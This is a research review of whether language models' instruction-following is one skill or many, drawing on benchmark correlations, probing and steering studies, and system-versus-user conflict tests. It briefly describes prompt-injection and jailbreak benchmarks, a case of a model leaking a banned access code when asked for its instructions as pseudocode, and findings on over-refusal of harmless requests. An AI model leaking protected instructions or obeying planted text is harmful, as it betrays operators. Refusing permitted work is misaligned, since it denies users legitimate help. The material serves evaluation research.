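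Sometimes the data make it impossible to control for capability. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on IFEval, on IFBench, on conflicts between system and user instructions, and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When the models reasoned before answering, they ranked in the same order on all four tests. Format compliance and obedience to system rules therefore have a perfect rank correlation in this set, but both also correlate perfectly with MMLU, so the partial correlation controlling for MMLU is undefined (zero divided by zero).

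### Correlations across kinds of compliance

Several recent studies compare the kinds of compliance more directly. *ComplexIF* (2026) sets constraints over conversations of 4 to 10 user turns and compares the results with those on IFBench's single-turn prompts. *IFMTBench* (2026) tests whether models follow instructions while translating and compares the results with those on IFEval. *IH-Benchmark* covers both system rules that a user contradicts and user requests that a tool's output contradicts.

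On refusal, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports safety tests of models acting as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. The tests include AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, and InjecAgent, which measures whether a model obeys instructions planted in the text its tools return. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including tests of refusal and over-refusal.

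| What the two tests measure | Study | Models | Correlation | Capability held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints in one turn; constraints over many turns | *ComplexIF* | 7 | 0.82 to 0.96, depending on scoring | No |
| IFEval constraints; instructions in translation | *IFMTBench* | 15 | 0.92 | No |
| System over user; user over tool output | *IH-Benchmark* | 32 | 0.83 | No |
| System rules on format; system rules on topic | *IH-Benchmark* | 32 | 0.49* | No |
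| Not completing harmful agent tasks; resisting jailbreaks | Wang and colleagues | 19 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Not completing harmful agent tasks; ignoring planted instructions | Wang and colleagues | 18 | −0.24* | No |
| Refusal; avoiding over-refusal | Desai and colleagues | 53 | Strongly negative | No |

Figures with an asterisk are this reference's own calculations from the scores in the two papers. All the numbers are rank correlations except 0.83, which is an ordinary (Pearson) correlation.

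The highest correlations are between fairly similar constraints in different settings, and model size may explain much of them. In *IFMTBench*, the smallest models came last on every test and the largest came first. The correlation with IFEval fell from 0.92 to 0.65 when only the eight best models were compared, and 0.65 is not statistically significant with so few models. Correlations usually fall when the models compared are more alike, so the drop does not prove that translation needs a separate skill. But it does mean that IFEval is a poor guide to which of several good models will follow translation instructions best.

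The 0.83 correlation in *IH-Benchmark* suggests that upholding system rules and ignoring instructions in tool output have something in common, which could easily be general capability. The 32 entries include the same models at different reasoning settings, so they are not independent. There can also be large exceptions to the correlation. With reasoning on, Grok 4.20 upheld system rules against users in 93% of cases, but upheld user requests against tool output in only 61%.

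The correlation of 0.49 is better evidence about whether the abilities are separate, because the two sets of rules differed only in content. Both came from the system prompt, and users challenged both. Grok 4.20 without reasoning kept to 77% of format rules and 98% of topic rules, whereas GPT-5 Mini with medium reasoning kept to 93% and 83%. This is a double dissociation, and the gaps are much larger than the variation between repeated runs. It is also the table's closest comparison between format compliance and refusal, since a model can often keep to a topic rule by declining to answer. None of these studies correlates an ordinary format test with a test of refusing harmful requests.

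Two tests of harmful compliance do agree well. Wang and colleagues found a partial correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a set of forbidden requests written as jailbreaks, which are worded to get around refusals, after controlling for a combined score on MMLU and GPQA. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but this is the only published coefficient in the table that controls for capability.

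AgentHarm scores do not seem to predict resistance to planted instructions. The correlation is −0.24, or about −0.29 with GPQA scores held fixed (again this reference's calculation), and neither is distinguishable from zero with 18 models. The result is harder to interpret because AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, so an incompetent model can look safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18, although it was one of the weakest models and resisted only 32% of the planted instructions.

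In the larger set of tests that Desai and colleagues used, refusal benchmarks often agreed poorly even with one another, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. Test format may be part of the reason, because the model rankings from a multiple-choice refusal test were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests with written answers.

The inverse relation between refusal and over-refusal was much clearer. Models that declined more harmful requests also tended to decline more harmless ones. In an item-level analysis, Desai and colleagues found stronger evidence of separate abilities for this pair than for any other pair of concepts. But they note that their model with one shared ability cannot represent an inverse relation, so the result is equally consistent with two abilities or a single readiness to comply.

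### Differences within one kind

Even format compliance may be several skills. Capital One's *Deconstructing instruction-following*, presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL in 2026, tested five models from different families on prompts with up to 20 constraints. Compliance varied with the type, number and position of the constraints, and some constraints made others easier or harder to follow. The study concludes that compliance is "not a monolithic capability."

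Differences in compliance between instruction types are weak evidence that instruction-following is several abilities. If exact word counts are harder than required keywords for every model, compliance will vary by type even if a single ability is responsible for both. The study's finding that different models have different weaknesses is better evidence, because if the constraints differed only in difficulty, the models would rank in the same order on each one. With only five models, though, it is hard to judge how general those weaknesses are.

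*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests instructions that go against habits models acquire in training, which usually uses tidy, correct and well-formatted answers. Its 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, ask for things like code without comments, ten pieces of advice with no list or paragraph breaks, or three sentences with one, two and three typos respectively. In one type, the model must answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right. Qwen3-235B-Instruct ranked 5th of 15 models on the original IFEval and 15th on this test.

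The scores by type show that following "unusual instructions" is not a single skill either. Across the 22 models tested in English, the rank correlation between making deliberate typos and using unusual formatting is 0.82. The correlation between leaving comments out of code and giving deliberately wrong answers is −0.01 in English and 0.18 in Chinese (all three correlations are this reference's own calculations). DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 72% on comment-free code in English and 0% on deliberately wrong answers. Claude 4 Opus scored 90% on wrong answers and 47% on unusual formatting, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 33% on wrong answers and 72% on unusual formatting.

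Some of this probably comes from reasoning. Getting exactly five of ten questions right takes planning, while leaving comments out of code does not. The version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering scored 58% on deliberately wrong answers in English, while the Instruct version, which doesn't, scored 22%. The Instruct version did slightly better on comment-free code, 85% to 80%. So scores on two instructions can be unrelated because one needs an extra skill, even if models recognise and accept both in the same way.

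One of the eight types hardly tests instruction-following. The model gets a multiple-choice question whose options are all wrong and is supposed to point this out, although nothing in the prompt asks it to. Most of the models did worst on this type, which lowers their overall scores for a reason that has little to do with following instructions.

Comparing models can also make two abilities look like one, even when they are clearly separate within each model. Farajidizaji and Raina found that their small models often gave the right answer when told to give a wrong one, but that accuracy and obedience usually both improved with size. On one set of arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 27% in the smallest model to 94% in the largest, while the rate of failure to obey fell sharply. Someone who saw only those scores might conclude that doing the task and following the instruction were one ability,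 although the results from the paired instructions show that they are not.

Farajidizaji and Raina also tried three wordings of each instruction. The wording mattered most for models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, the range in which models went from mostly ignoring the unusual instruction to mostly following it. Rephrasing the prompts could by itself change a correlation based on models of that size.

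### What distorts the correlations

When most models score near the maximum on a test, its correlations with other tests usually come out too low. Mao and Chen (2026) note in *IFHierBench* that some models with under 10 billion parameters already exceed 80% on IFEval. On their own test, which nests constraints inside particular parts of a document, the best of seven models barely exceeded 50%. When most models score within a few points of each other, chance largely decides their order. Desai and colleagues therefore excluded four benchmarks on which the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the possible range. Models followed the topic rules in *IH-Benchmark* 94% of the time on average, so those rules may have a milder form of this problem, and their true correlation with format rules could be higher than the measured 0.49.

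Correlations across a small set of models can be misleading. With seven models, Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and a test of whether models correctly recognise harmless behaviour in other agents' records, which suggested a trade-off between refusing harm and recognising what is harmless. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the team drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. *ComplexIF* also has only seven models, so its high figures need the same caution.

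Shared training data tends to raise the correlation between scores on different kinds of instruction. Zheng and colleagues trained models on about 7,200 prompts with IFEval-style constraints, half of them rewritten so that the user contradicted the system prompt. Compared with the best untrained setup, Qwen3-4B gained 16 points on IFBench and 23 on system-user conflicts. If only some developers use such a mixture, the two scores will be correlated across models. Controlling for general capability would not remove that effect, because Zheng and colleagues' training barely changed Qwen3-4B's MMLU score.

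Automated graders can also create a correlation. When Desai and colleagues separated benchmarks graded by a language model from the others, sharing a grading type strongly predicted that two benchmarks would rank models alike, while measuring the same concept no longer did. Two tests of different kinds of compliance may therefore agree because their graders give higher scores to the same style of answer.

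Checking responses with a program avoids relying on a grader's taste, but it can still penalise the wrong thing. According to *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), one common setup for IFEval checks a model's reasoning as well as its final answer, so a model can fail a ban on commas because it used one in its reasoning. Desai and colleagues found another case in bAbI, a reasoning test that they excluded from their analysis. Its prompt told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 sampled questions had two-word answers, such as "west north." Any model that obeyed the instruction got those questions wrong, and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on all of them.

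## Inside the model: format, length and wording constraints

Benchmark scores cannot show whether a model uses the same components to keep to a word limit and to avoid commas. Studies of activations give more direct evidence, and many look at format compliance, where a short program can label each response. The models studied are small by today's standards, and several date from 2023.

### A signal before the answer begins

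If instruction-following were a single capability, one direction in activation space might separate the prompts a model will follow correctly from those it won't, whatever the instruction. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, looked for such a direction in four chat models. They took five kinds of instruction from IFEval: include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a keyword a minimum number of times, leave placeholders such as "[name]", and end with an exact sentence. They combined each kind with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé or a joke about programmers, so that the task would not reveal the instruction. They then trained linear probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether the response would comply.

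The probes worked on new tasks but failed on new kinds of instruction. The scores below are AUCs, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Probe on new tasks | Knowing only the kind of instruction | Probe on a new kind of instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

Training on more kinds of instruction didn't help. With 23 kinds and 20 tasks for each, the average for unfamiliar instructions was still between 0.44 and 0.57. Scores for particular categories ranged from 0.12 to 0.94, but the extremes probably mean little. Mistral-7B avoided commas in only about 6% of its responses, so its score of 0.94 in that category depends on very few cases.

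The middle column of the table gives reason to doubt the good scores as well. The models' success rates varied widely between kinds of instruction. For example, they included required keywords 79% to 94% of the time, but avoided banned ones only 19% to 36% of the time. A predictor that used only the model's usual success rate for each kind of instruction would therefore do well without any information about the particular response. The middle column gives such a predictor's score, calculated from the success rates that Heo and colleagues published. The predictor outscores the probe in every model, and its scores rank the four models in the same order as the probe's.

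This comparison is fair only if a single probe covered all five kinds of instruction, which the paper doesn't specify. If one did, it may mostly have learned to tell the instructions apart, which would also explain why it didn't work on a new one. In the paper's plots, successes and failures form separate groups for three keyword instructions, but the models mostly failed at one and mostly succeeded at the other two, so the groups may also reflect differences between the instructions.

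*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It used activations from the end of the prompt to predict which of five ingredients a model would leave out of a dish. Probes on an early layer scored 67% to 94%, depending on the ingredient, exactly the same as always guessing the more common outcome. Probes on the middle layers beat that baseline modestly, and only for some ingredients.

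Steering gives better evidence that Heo and colleagues' direction encodes more than the kind of instruction. Moving the activations along it raised compliance by two to six percentage points (from 58% to 64% in Mistral-7B, for example), while moving them in random directions lowered compliance in all four models. The team steered the same prompts it had used to derive the direction, but reports only slightly worse results on held-out prompts. A direction that encoded only which instruction was in the prompt would not obviously improve compliance, so this one probably contains some real signal.

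To find out what the signal represents, Heo and colleagues took 20 prompts that banned certain keywords and reworded them, switched to more familiar tasks, or made the instruction easier. They then compared the resulting shifts in the activations with the direction. Rewording produced the closest match, which fits the common experience that rephrasing a prompt can fix a failure. But the test covered one kind of instruction in two Llama 2 models, and it did not check whether the rewordings that moved the activations furthest along the direction also made the models more likely to follow the instruction.

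### One general probe against nine specialists

Rocchetti and Ferrara tested for a common signal across a wider range of instructions. Their nine tasks were to write a sentence with an exact number of characters, write one with an exact number of words, produce JSON, include a word, exclude a word, keep to a topic, express a given sentiment, write a toxic or non-toxic comment, and use a formal or informal style. They trained probes to tell whether a response complied with its prompt, using specialist probes for each task and general probes for all nine. If models represent compliance in the same way across tasks, a general probe should do about as well as the specialists.

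The failed responses were fluent, such as a 20-word sentence used as a failed answer to a request for five words. A probe therefore couldn't distinguish failures by poor writing alone and had to detect whether the response matched the request. JSON may be an exception, since the paper's example of a JSON failure is malformed text.

| Average accuracy | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
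| Character count specialist (highest) | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Mean of the nine specialists | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| General probe | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Topic specialist (lowest) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

On these averages, the general probe is only 4 to 8 points behind the typical specialist, and it beats the topic specialist in all three models. That is a modest gap to support a claim of separate mechanisms. But the averages somewhat understate the gap, because they include positions between the prompt and the answer, where all the probes score about 0.5. If those positions make up a third of the average, the gap elsewhere is about 7 to 12 points.

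The general probe's accuracy, whether high or low, is weak evidence about whether the tasks share a signal. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so it can add up nine unrelated cues and do fairly well on every task without finding anything the tasks share. Pooling the tasks can also hide a signal they do share. Balp-Straffon and colleagues studied four conflicts between system rules and user requests, and found that the average of four separately trained directions steered the model better than one direction trained on all four conflicts together, because the conflicts with the largest shifts in activation dominated the pooled direction.

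Testing each specialist on the other tasks avoids both problems. Rocchetti and Ferrara found that most transfer was weak and limited to small groups of tasks. Llama's topic probe was among the exceptions, reaching 0.78 to 0.87 on sentiment and word exclusion. Topic and sentiment are plausibly related, but it is less obvious what skill topic shares with word exclusion, other than comparing a response's content with what the prompt asked for.

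The tasks also differed in which layers their signal appeared in. Probes for character count, word count, JSON and word exclusion passed 90% accuracy within the first layers, while those for topic, sentiment, toxicity, style and word inclusion did best in later ones. Rocchetti and Ferrara read this as a progression from structure to meaning. This fits most of the tasks, but word exclusion and word inclusion both depend on whether a word is present, and the probe for exclusion succeeded early while the one for inclusion did best late. The depth at which a probe succeeds may therefore depend on the choice of example sentences as well as the skill involved.

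### Removing one task's information

For their removal test, Rocchetti and Ferrara trained a linear probe on one task, removed its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, removed that direction too, and continued until accuracy fell below 55%. They then removed all of these directions from the activations for a different task, tested that task's own probe on what remained, and calculated

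normalised drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ (accuracy before − 0.5)

A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 gives 0.5, meaning that the other task's probe has lost half of its advantage over guessing.

Removing the information that one task's probe used usually did little damage to the probes for other tasks. When it did damage another probe, the reverse removal often did not. If all the tasks drew on one signal, removing it through any of them should have damaged all the others. In Llama, the topic probe depended on information used for sentiment and word exclusion, and in Qwen, the style probe depended on information used for several other tasks. Removing what the general probe had learned hardly affected most of the specialist probes.

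This is evidence about the probes, not about the model's behaviour. The small effects could also arise because the best probes for two tasks may come from different layers, and a direction in one layer may not correspond to the same thing in another. Rocchetti and Ferrara acknowledge this mismatch but argue that the main directions are stable enough across layers for the comparison to work, since related tasks still grouped together.

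Those groups come from a further analysis that compared the information used by each pair of probes and clustered the tasks by similarity. No two tasks came out as nearly the same. Word exclusion and toxicity were in the same group in all three models, perhaps because both involve checking for something unwanted. The paper also names the structural tasks as a recurring group, but they were split up in Llama, where character count was on its own, JSON was with style and topic, and word count was with toxicity and sentiment. If instruction-following is built from a fixed set of component skills, the three models do not seem to divide it in the same way.

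Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that following instructions is "skillful coordination" of many linguistic abilities, with no universal mechanism for checking constraints. The best support for this view is the transfer results, which show that a readout of success at one task usually doesn't predict success at another.

### Whether models plan to comply

Rocchetti and Ferrara also tracked the probes' accuracy throughout a response. It stayed near 0.5 until the answer began, rose sharply, remained at about 0.85 to 0.95 during the answer, and peaked at the marker that ends the model's turn. They conclude that models monitor their compliance as they write rather than plan it in advance.

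The first half of that conclusion may follow from how the team built the data. They collected a fixed set of responses, some from four language models and some from existing text collections, and fed each one, along with a prompt, through the models under study, which did not write answers during the experiment. The failures were answers that would have been correct for a different version of the prompt. For example, a request for a five-word sentence might appear once with a five-word sentence and once with a 20-word one.

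A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the end of the prompt are the same whichever answer the experimenters supply next. A probe at that position would therefore score about 0.5, even if the model planned every word of its own answers.

The evidence for monitoring has a similar limitation. It shows that a model's activations carry information about whether a response fits the prompt as the model reads it. That information could be useful for writing, but a model might detect that someone else's text breaks a word limit and still break the limit in its own. A fair test of planning would have each model write its own answers to many prompts, as Heo and colleagues did, and then compare successes and failures within a single kind of instruction.

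### Steering one constraint at a time

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, steered models with a separate vector for each constraint. They took many pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained the instruction, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a request for JSON. The vector for a constraint is the average difference in activations at the end of the prompt:

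*v* = average of (*h* with the instruction − *h* without it)

They steered the model by adding the vector at every position in one layer. For format constraints, they chose the strength so that the activation along *v* matched its usual level on prompts that contain the instruction.

Steering in this way could make a model follow an instruction it had never received. Across 163 format prompts from IFEval with the instruction removed, four models met the constraint by accident about 10% of the time, and steering raised this to about 30%. For upper and lower case, steering Phi-3 or Gemma 2 2B without the instruction worked better than giving the instruction in words. When the prompts included the instruction, steering notably improved results further in only two of the four models. *RealControlBench* (2026) builds a test around the same idea, using constraints on capitals, length, punctuation,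 the final sentence and an exact string. The prompt contains only the question, so the model gets no help from the wording of an instruction.

The vectors seem to represent the subject matter of an instruction more than any general demand to comply. Stolfo and colleagues found that the JSON vector made curly brackets and the word "json" more likely, while the vector for answering in Urdu did the same for "Islam" and "Pakistan". Vectors for banning a word, such as "books" or "fish", often made that word more likely. The team got better results by making a vector for including the word and subtracting it.

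That fix also shows that some constraints share a direction, since the same vector with opposite signs can make the model include or exclude a word. Length constraints can also share a direction. A single vector made from general requests for brevity, such as "Be concise", improved Phi-3's compliance with each limit from one to five sentences. Stronger steering produced shorter answers. Asked for a film plot, Phi-3 wrote 324 words with no steering, 81 words at a strength of 20, and a single sentence of 23 words at 40. A shorter answer is more likely to meet an upper limit, so this improvement doesn't require any counting. But vectors made from requests for an exact number of sentences also improved accuracy for four of the five lengths tested.

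Other constraints have no usable vector. It was hard to steer a model to end with an exact sentence, because the sentence differed from prompt to prompt and averaging across prompts lost its wording. Steering helped at almost no layer when the constraint was to put a title in double angular brackets, and strong steering could make a model repeat the bracket over and over.

The best layer for steering varied between constraints, which could mean that different parts of the model handle them. In Phi-3, with no instruction in the prompt, the best layer was 10 for avoiding commas, 18 for lower case and 28 for upper case. These numbers are weak evidence, though, because the best layer for lower case moved from 18 to 30 when the prompt included the instruction, and the team chose each layer using only eight test prompts per constraint.

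Stolfo and colleagues steered for two constraints at once, such as a format and a length, or lower case and a banned word, and compliance with both improved. They added each vector at its own layer because earlier work had found that merging several into one was largely unsuccessful. If every vector mainly made the model more obedient in general, merging them shouldn't matter much. The vectors' ability to work together suggests that the constraints are somewhat independent, although the team expected conflicting constraints to cause trouble.

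Vectors from instruction-tuned models also worked in their base models. In Gemma 2 2B, they worked better than vectors from the base model. Instruction tuning therefore seems to sharpen directions that already exist. This fits Hewitt and colleagues' finding that base models have much of the ability to follow instructions before instruction tuning.

A single direction may not be the right unit to look for. *SAIF* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features chosen from a very large dictionary. It argues that a single feature tends to correspond to a word-level concept and can barely affect an instruction that takes a whole sentence to state, so it steers with a set of features for each instruction. The set is needed partly because sparse autoencoders tend to split one concept into several features, so this need does not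 by itself show that the model treats an instruction as several things.

### Instruction vectors that work in combination

Stolfo and colleagues' method is based on the assumption that adding a vector at one layer reproduces an instruction's effect well. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, found this only partly right. They used eight simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of an adjective or saying whether an animal can fly. Because these are tasks rather than format constraints, the results are only indirect evidence about word limits and JSON, but the experiment is cleaner because the instruction comes entirely before the question.

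Bigoulaeva and colleagues copied activations from one run of the model into another. In the first run, the model received an instruction followed by a question. In the second, a meaningless filler token replaced the instruction. Copying the activations from the end of the instruction onto the filler often moved the correct answer far up the model's ranking of possible next words. Since the copied activations come from before the question, they cannot contain information about the particular adjective or animal. The model must already have formed a representation of the instruction itself, which the paper calls an instruction vector.

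These vectors are easy to tell apart. When the team wrote 200 versions of each instruction, a linear probe identified the task with over 98% accuracy, in base models as well as tuned ones. But copying the vectors from two layers together had a greater effect than the sum of copying each alone:

effect(layers *i* and *j*) > effect(layer *i*) + effect(layer *j*)

Layers 3 and 7 worked well together but poorly separately on the question of whether an animal can fly. Some of this could be because the team measured success as one divided by the correct answer's rank. A rise from 100th to 10th place then adds only 0.09, while a rise from 100th to first adds 0.99, so the combined effect of two equal pushes can look larger than the sum of their separate effects. But the pattern also appears in the models' raw scores for each word, which don't have this problem.

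If instructions act through several layers in combination, an intervention at one layer may underestimate their effect. This applies both to steering with a single vector and to removing a probe's linear directions from the activations. A shared mechanism whose effect depends on how layers interact could therefore survive Rocchetti and Ferrara's removal test.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues then traced how information travels from the instruction to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They recorded which attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, lay on the important routes. For three of the tasks, the heads were nearly the same in the first two layers but differed in later ones. The team concludes that shared early components build the instruction vector, which then selects a task-specific circuit to answer the question. They think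 base models can already build the vectors, and tuning enables them to select a circuit.

This account would explain how instruction-following could be one process at the beginning and many at the end, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the vectors themselves. The main similarity figures compare two settings of the tracing method on the same task, not different tasks, so the claim that tasks share their early heads depends largely on how alike their heat maps look. Even for a single task, the overlap between settings was 0.81 to 0.91 in the first two layers but only 0.18 to 0.48 in the later layers reported. If the late pattern changes that much with the method, some of the difference between tasks may be noise.

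### Neurons and experts

A finer-grained approach is to ask which individual neurons respond to which instructions. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, collected 1,200 instructions of six types: classification, code, general questions, creative or open-ended writing, mathematics and summarising. For each instruction, they recorded how often each neuron was active as the model read the text, and kept the most frequently active ones. They then measured how far the sets of neurons for two instructions overlapped:

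overlap = neurons in both sets ÷ neurons in either set

Instructions of the same type shared more neurons than instructions of different types, especially for classification, code, mathematics and summarising. Different types also shared some neurons, with particularly high overlap between classification and summarising. Zhang and colleagues interpret the neurons that recur across types as general and the rest as specialised. They present the overlaps as heat maps and give no count of the neurons in each group, so the study doesn't show what percentage is shared.

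They also studied a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen1.5-MoE, in which each layer has 60 small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each piece of text to four of them. In the tuned version, only 12 expert numbers fill the 30 places in the top-five lists for the six types, and expert 52 is on every list. This overlap may overstate how much the types share, because the totals seem to combine experts that have the same number in different layers, which are separate subnetworks with no special connection. In the more careful comparison, which keeps the layers apart, correlations were much higher within a type than between types.

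Tuning changed which neurons were active more than it changed how often the model used each expert. For the same instruction, the overlap between the neurons active before and after tuning was between 0.38 and 0.62, depending on the model and type of instruction. The correlation between expert use before and after tuning was above 0.9. Tuning therefore seems to leave the routing of text almost unchanged and to alter what happens within the experts.

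Neither result shows that these neurons cause a model to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues measured activity as the model read the request, and requests for code contain different words from requests for a summary. A neuron that responds to programming vocabulary would count as specific to code instructions even if it had nothing to do with following them. Switching off the neurons for one instruction type and testing the model on all six would address this, but Zhang and colleagues did not do this.

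### Shared parts and specific signals

Stolfo and colleagues and Bigoulaeva and colleagues found representations of what the prompt asks for, whereas Heo and colleagues and Rocchetti and Ferrara looked for a signal of whether the response will meet the request, or already has. This difference helps explain why instructions to include and exclude a word can share a steering vector, since both are about the same word, even though Rocchetti and Ferrara's probes for meeting them behave quite differently.

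The different vectors for "use lower case" and "reply in JSON" are compatible with instruction-following being either one capability or many, because even a single, universal mechanism would need a distinct representation of each instruction to apply the right rule. The evidence against a universal mechanism is that the signals of success mostly fail to carry over from one kind of instruction to another. This evidence is fairly consistent across two studies and seven models, though all of it comes from linear or very simple probes.

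On balance, the results support partly shared components, though most of the measured signal is specific to each constraint. The sharing is clearest between closely related constraints, such as different sentence limits, and there are hints of it in the early layers. These results are compatible with the separate IFEval factor that Hardy and colleagues found across models, because scores can rise together without shared components.

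Two fairly simple experiments would narrow the remaining uncertainty. The first would steer a model with the vector for one constraint and measure compliance with all the others, since existing tests mostly try each vector on the constraint it came from or a closely related one. If the lower-case vector also helped models keep to a requested number of bullet points, it would have to contain something more general than lower case. The second would remove the general probe's directions while a model writes its own answers. If a universal mechanism depended on those directions, the model would then fail on every kind of constraint.

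## Inside the model: system rules against user requests

To keep to a word limit, a model only has to read and follow one instruction. When a user contradicts a system rule, the model also has to detect the conflict, keep track of which instruction came from the operator and which from the user, and follow the higher-ranking one.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) used models' written reasoning to locate their failures. Sometimes a model omitted or misstated an instruction in its reasoning, sometimes it listed the right instructions but chose the wrong one to follow, and sometimes it chose correctly but broke the rule in its answer. The most common failure varied between models. On format conflicts, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures came mostly from choosing the wrong instruction when the system rule and user request were adjacent, but increasingly from overlooking the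 system rule as harmless chat separated them. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on security tasks, it had usually chosen the right instruction but didn't follow it in its answer. In one security example, the system prompt banned any mention of a secret access code, and a user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode. The model noted the ban in its reasoning, then included the access code in the pseudocode.

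Another of their experiments doesn't depend on written reasoning, which may not reflect everything a model computes. A system prompt told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and a user later asked for French. Obedience to the system prompt fell from 62% to zero as the chat between the two instructions grew from one exchange to eight. When asked directly whether the instructions conflicted, the model answered correctly almost every time, so it could detect the conflict without acting on it.

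### How often the system side wins

Most later work starts from a result by Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Control Illusion*. They added six pairs of opposed constraints, such as "at least 300 words" and "less than 50 words", to 100 everyday writing tasks. They tested each constraint in the system prompt with its opposite in the user's message.

| % of responses that met the constraint | One constraint, no conflict | System prompt against user | Constraints labelled, priority stated in words |
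|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86 | 10 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 | 7 | 52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90 | 14 | 80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 20 | 78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85 | 43 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 47 | 75 |

Every model did much better when the prompt labelled the constraints and stated which one took priority (last column). The models could follow an explicitly stated priority, but they didn't give a constraint priority because it was in the system prompt. Being better at following individual constraints didn't make up for this. Llama-3.1-70B met more single constraints than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but sided with the system prompt less often.

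When two conflicting constraints were both in the user's message with no stated priority, all six models used lower case more often than capitals and wrote more than ten sentences more often than fewer than five. A model can therefore appear to obey its operator when the operator's instruction matches what the model would have done anyway.

Few responses mentioned the conflict between the system prompt and the user's request. The share ranged from 0.1% for Qwen to 20% for Llama-3.1-70B. When the Llama model mentioned the conflict, it followed the user in 38% of cases and the system prompt in 31%. When GPT-4o mentioned it, it almost never followed the user, but it satisfied neither instruction in about half of those cases.

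Some of the difficulty might come from spreading instructions over several messages. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *IHEval* with nine tasks in three settings: everything in one message, instructions in several messages that agree, and instructions in several messages that conflict. GPT-4o scored 92%, 91% and 70%. Llama-3.1-70B scored 92%, 79% and 14%, so splitting the instructions lowered its score by 13 points and the conflict lowered it by another 65. Performance also depended heavily on the type of conflict. GPT-4o mini resisted 95.5% of attempts to extract a password from its system prompt, but scored zero when an attacker planted an instruction in a tool's output.

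These models are all old, and the newest ones do far better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 99.99% on the company's tests in which users try to override higher-ranking instructions, and describes those tests as saturated. On malicious instructions hidden in third-party content, the score rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The tests come from the same automated red-teaming programme that OpenAI uses to train the model, so they may not show how it handles other conflicts. Still, the results make it hard to argue that language models are inherently unable to prioritise higher-ranking instructions. The studies of internal mechanisms below mostly use Llama-3.1-8B, which fails often enough to be useful for studying these conflicts.

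### Moving the same rule between messages

A model that follows the user over the system prompt may be ignoring the system prompt's higher rank, or it may tend to follow that particular constraint wherever it appears, or whichever instruction comes last. To separate these explanations, Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested 41 pairs of opposed constraints under four conditions, with each constraint taking each position in turn.

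| System prompt | User's message | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint | Task | Whether the model obeys an unopposed system rule |
| Empty | One constraint and task | Whether it obeys an unopposed user |
| One constraint | The opposite constraint and task | Which side wins when rank differs |
| Empty | Both constraints and task | Which constraint wins when rank is equal |

The last condition is the same-channel control. It contains the same two sentences as the conflict, but both come from the user. Subtracting one result from the other isolates the effect of the system prompt:

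authority effect = (how often the system's constraint wins) − (how often the same constraint wins when it comes first in the user's message)

If a model likes bullet points, or likes whatever it read last, that should affect both terms about equally.

Gemma-4-31B followed a constraint 45 percentage points more often when it was in the system prompt. The effect was +20 points for gpt-oss-20b and +19 for Gemma-4-E4B, but close to zero for Gemma-4-E2B (−3) and Gemma-3-27B (+2). Gemma-3-27B is a good check on the method because its chat template has no system role and pastes the system text into the user's message. Qwen2.5-7B (−15), Llama-3.3-70B (−26) and Llama-3.1-8B (−29) followed a constraint less often when it was in the system prompt.

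This is strong evidence that a model's ability to comply is separate from whose instructions it follows. Every model almost always met the constraints when nothing opposed them, yet Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. A lack of skill can't explain that, since the model met the same constraints from the same position when there was no conflict. The authority effects also show that preference and word order are not the whole explanation.

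This is only a single dissociation, though. The opposite case would be a model that reliably prioritizes the operator's instruction but gets the format wrong, and a test like this would usually count that response as following neither instruction. Scores are also so high when instructions don't conflict that they vary too little to tell whether more skilled models choose better when instructions do conflict.

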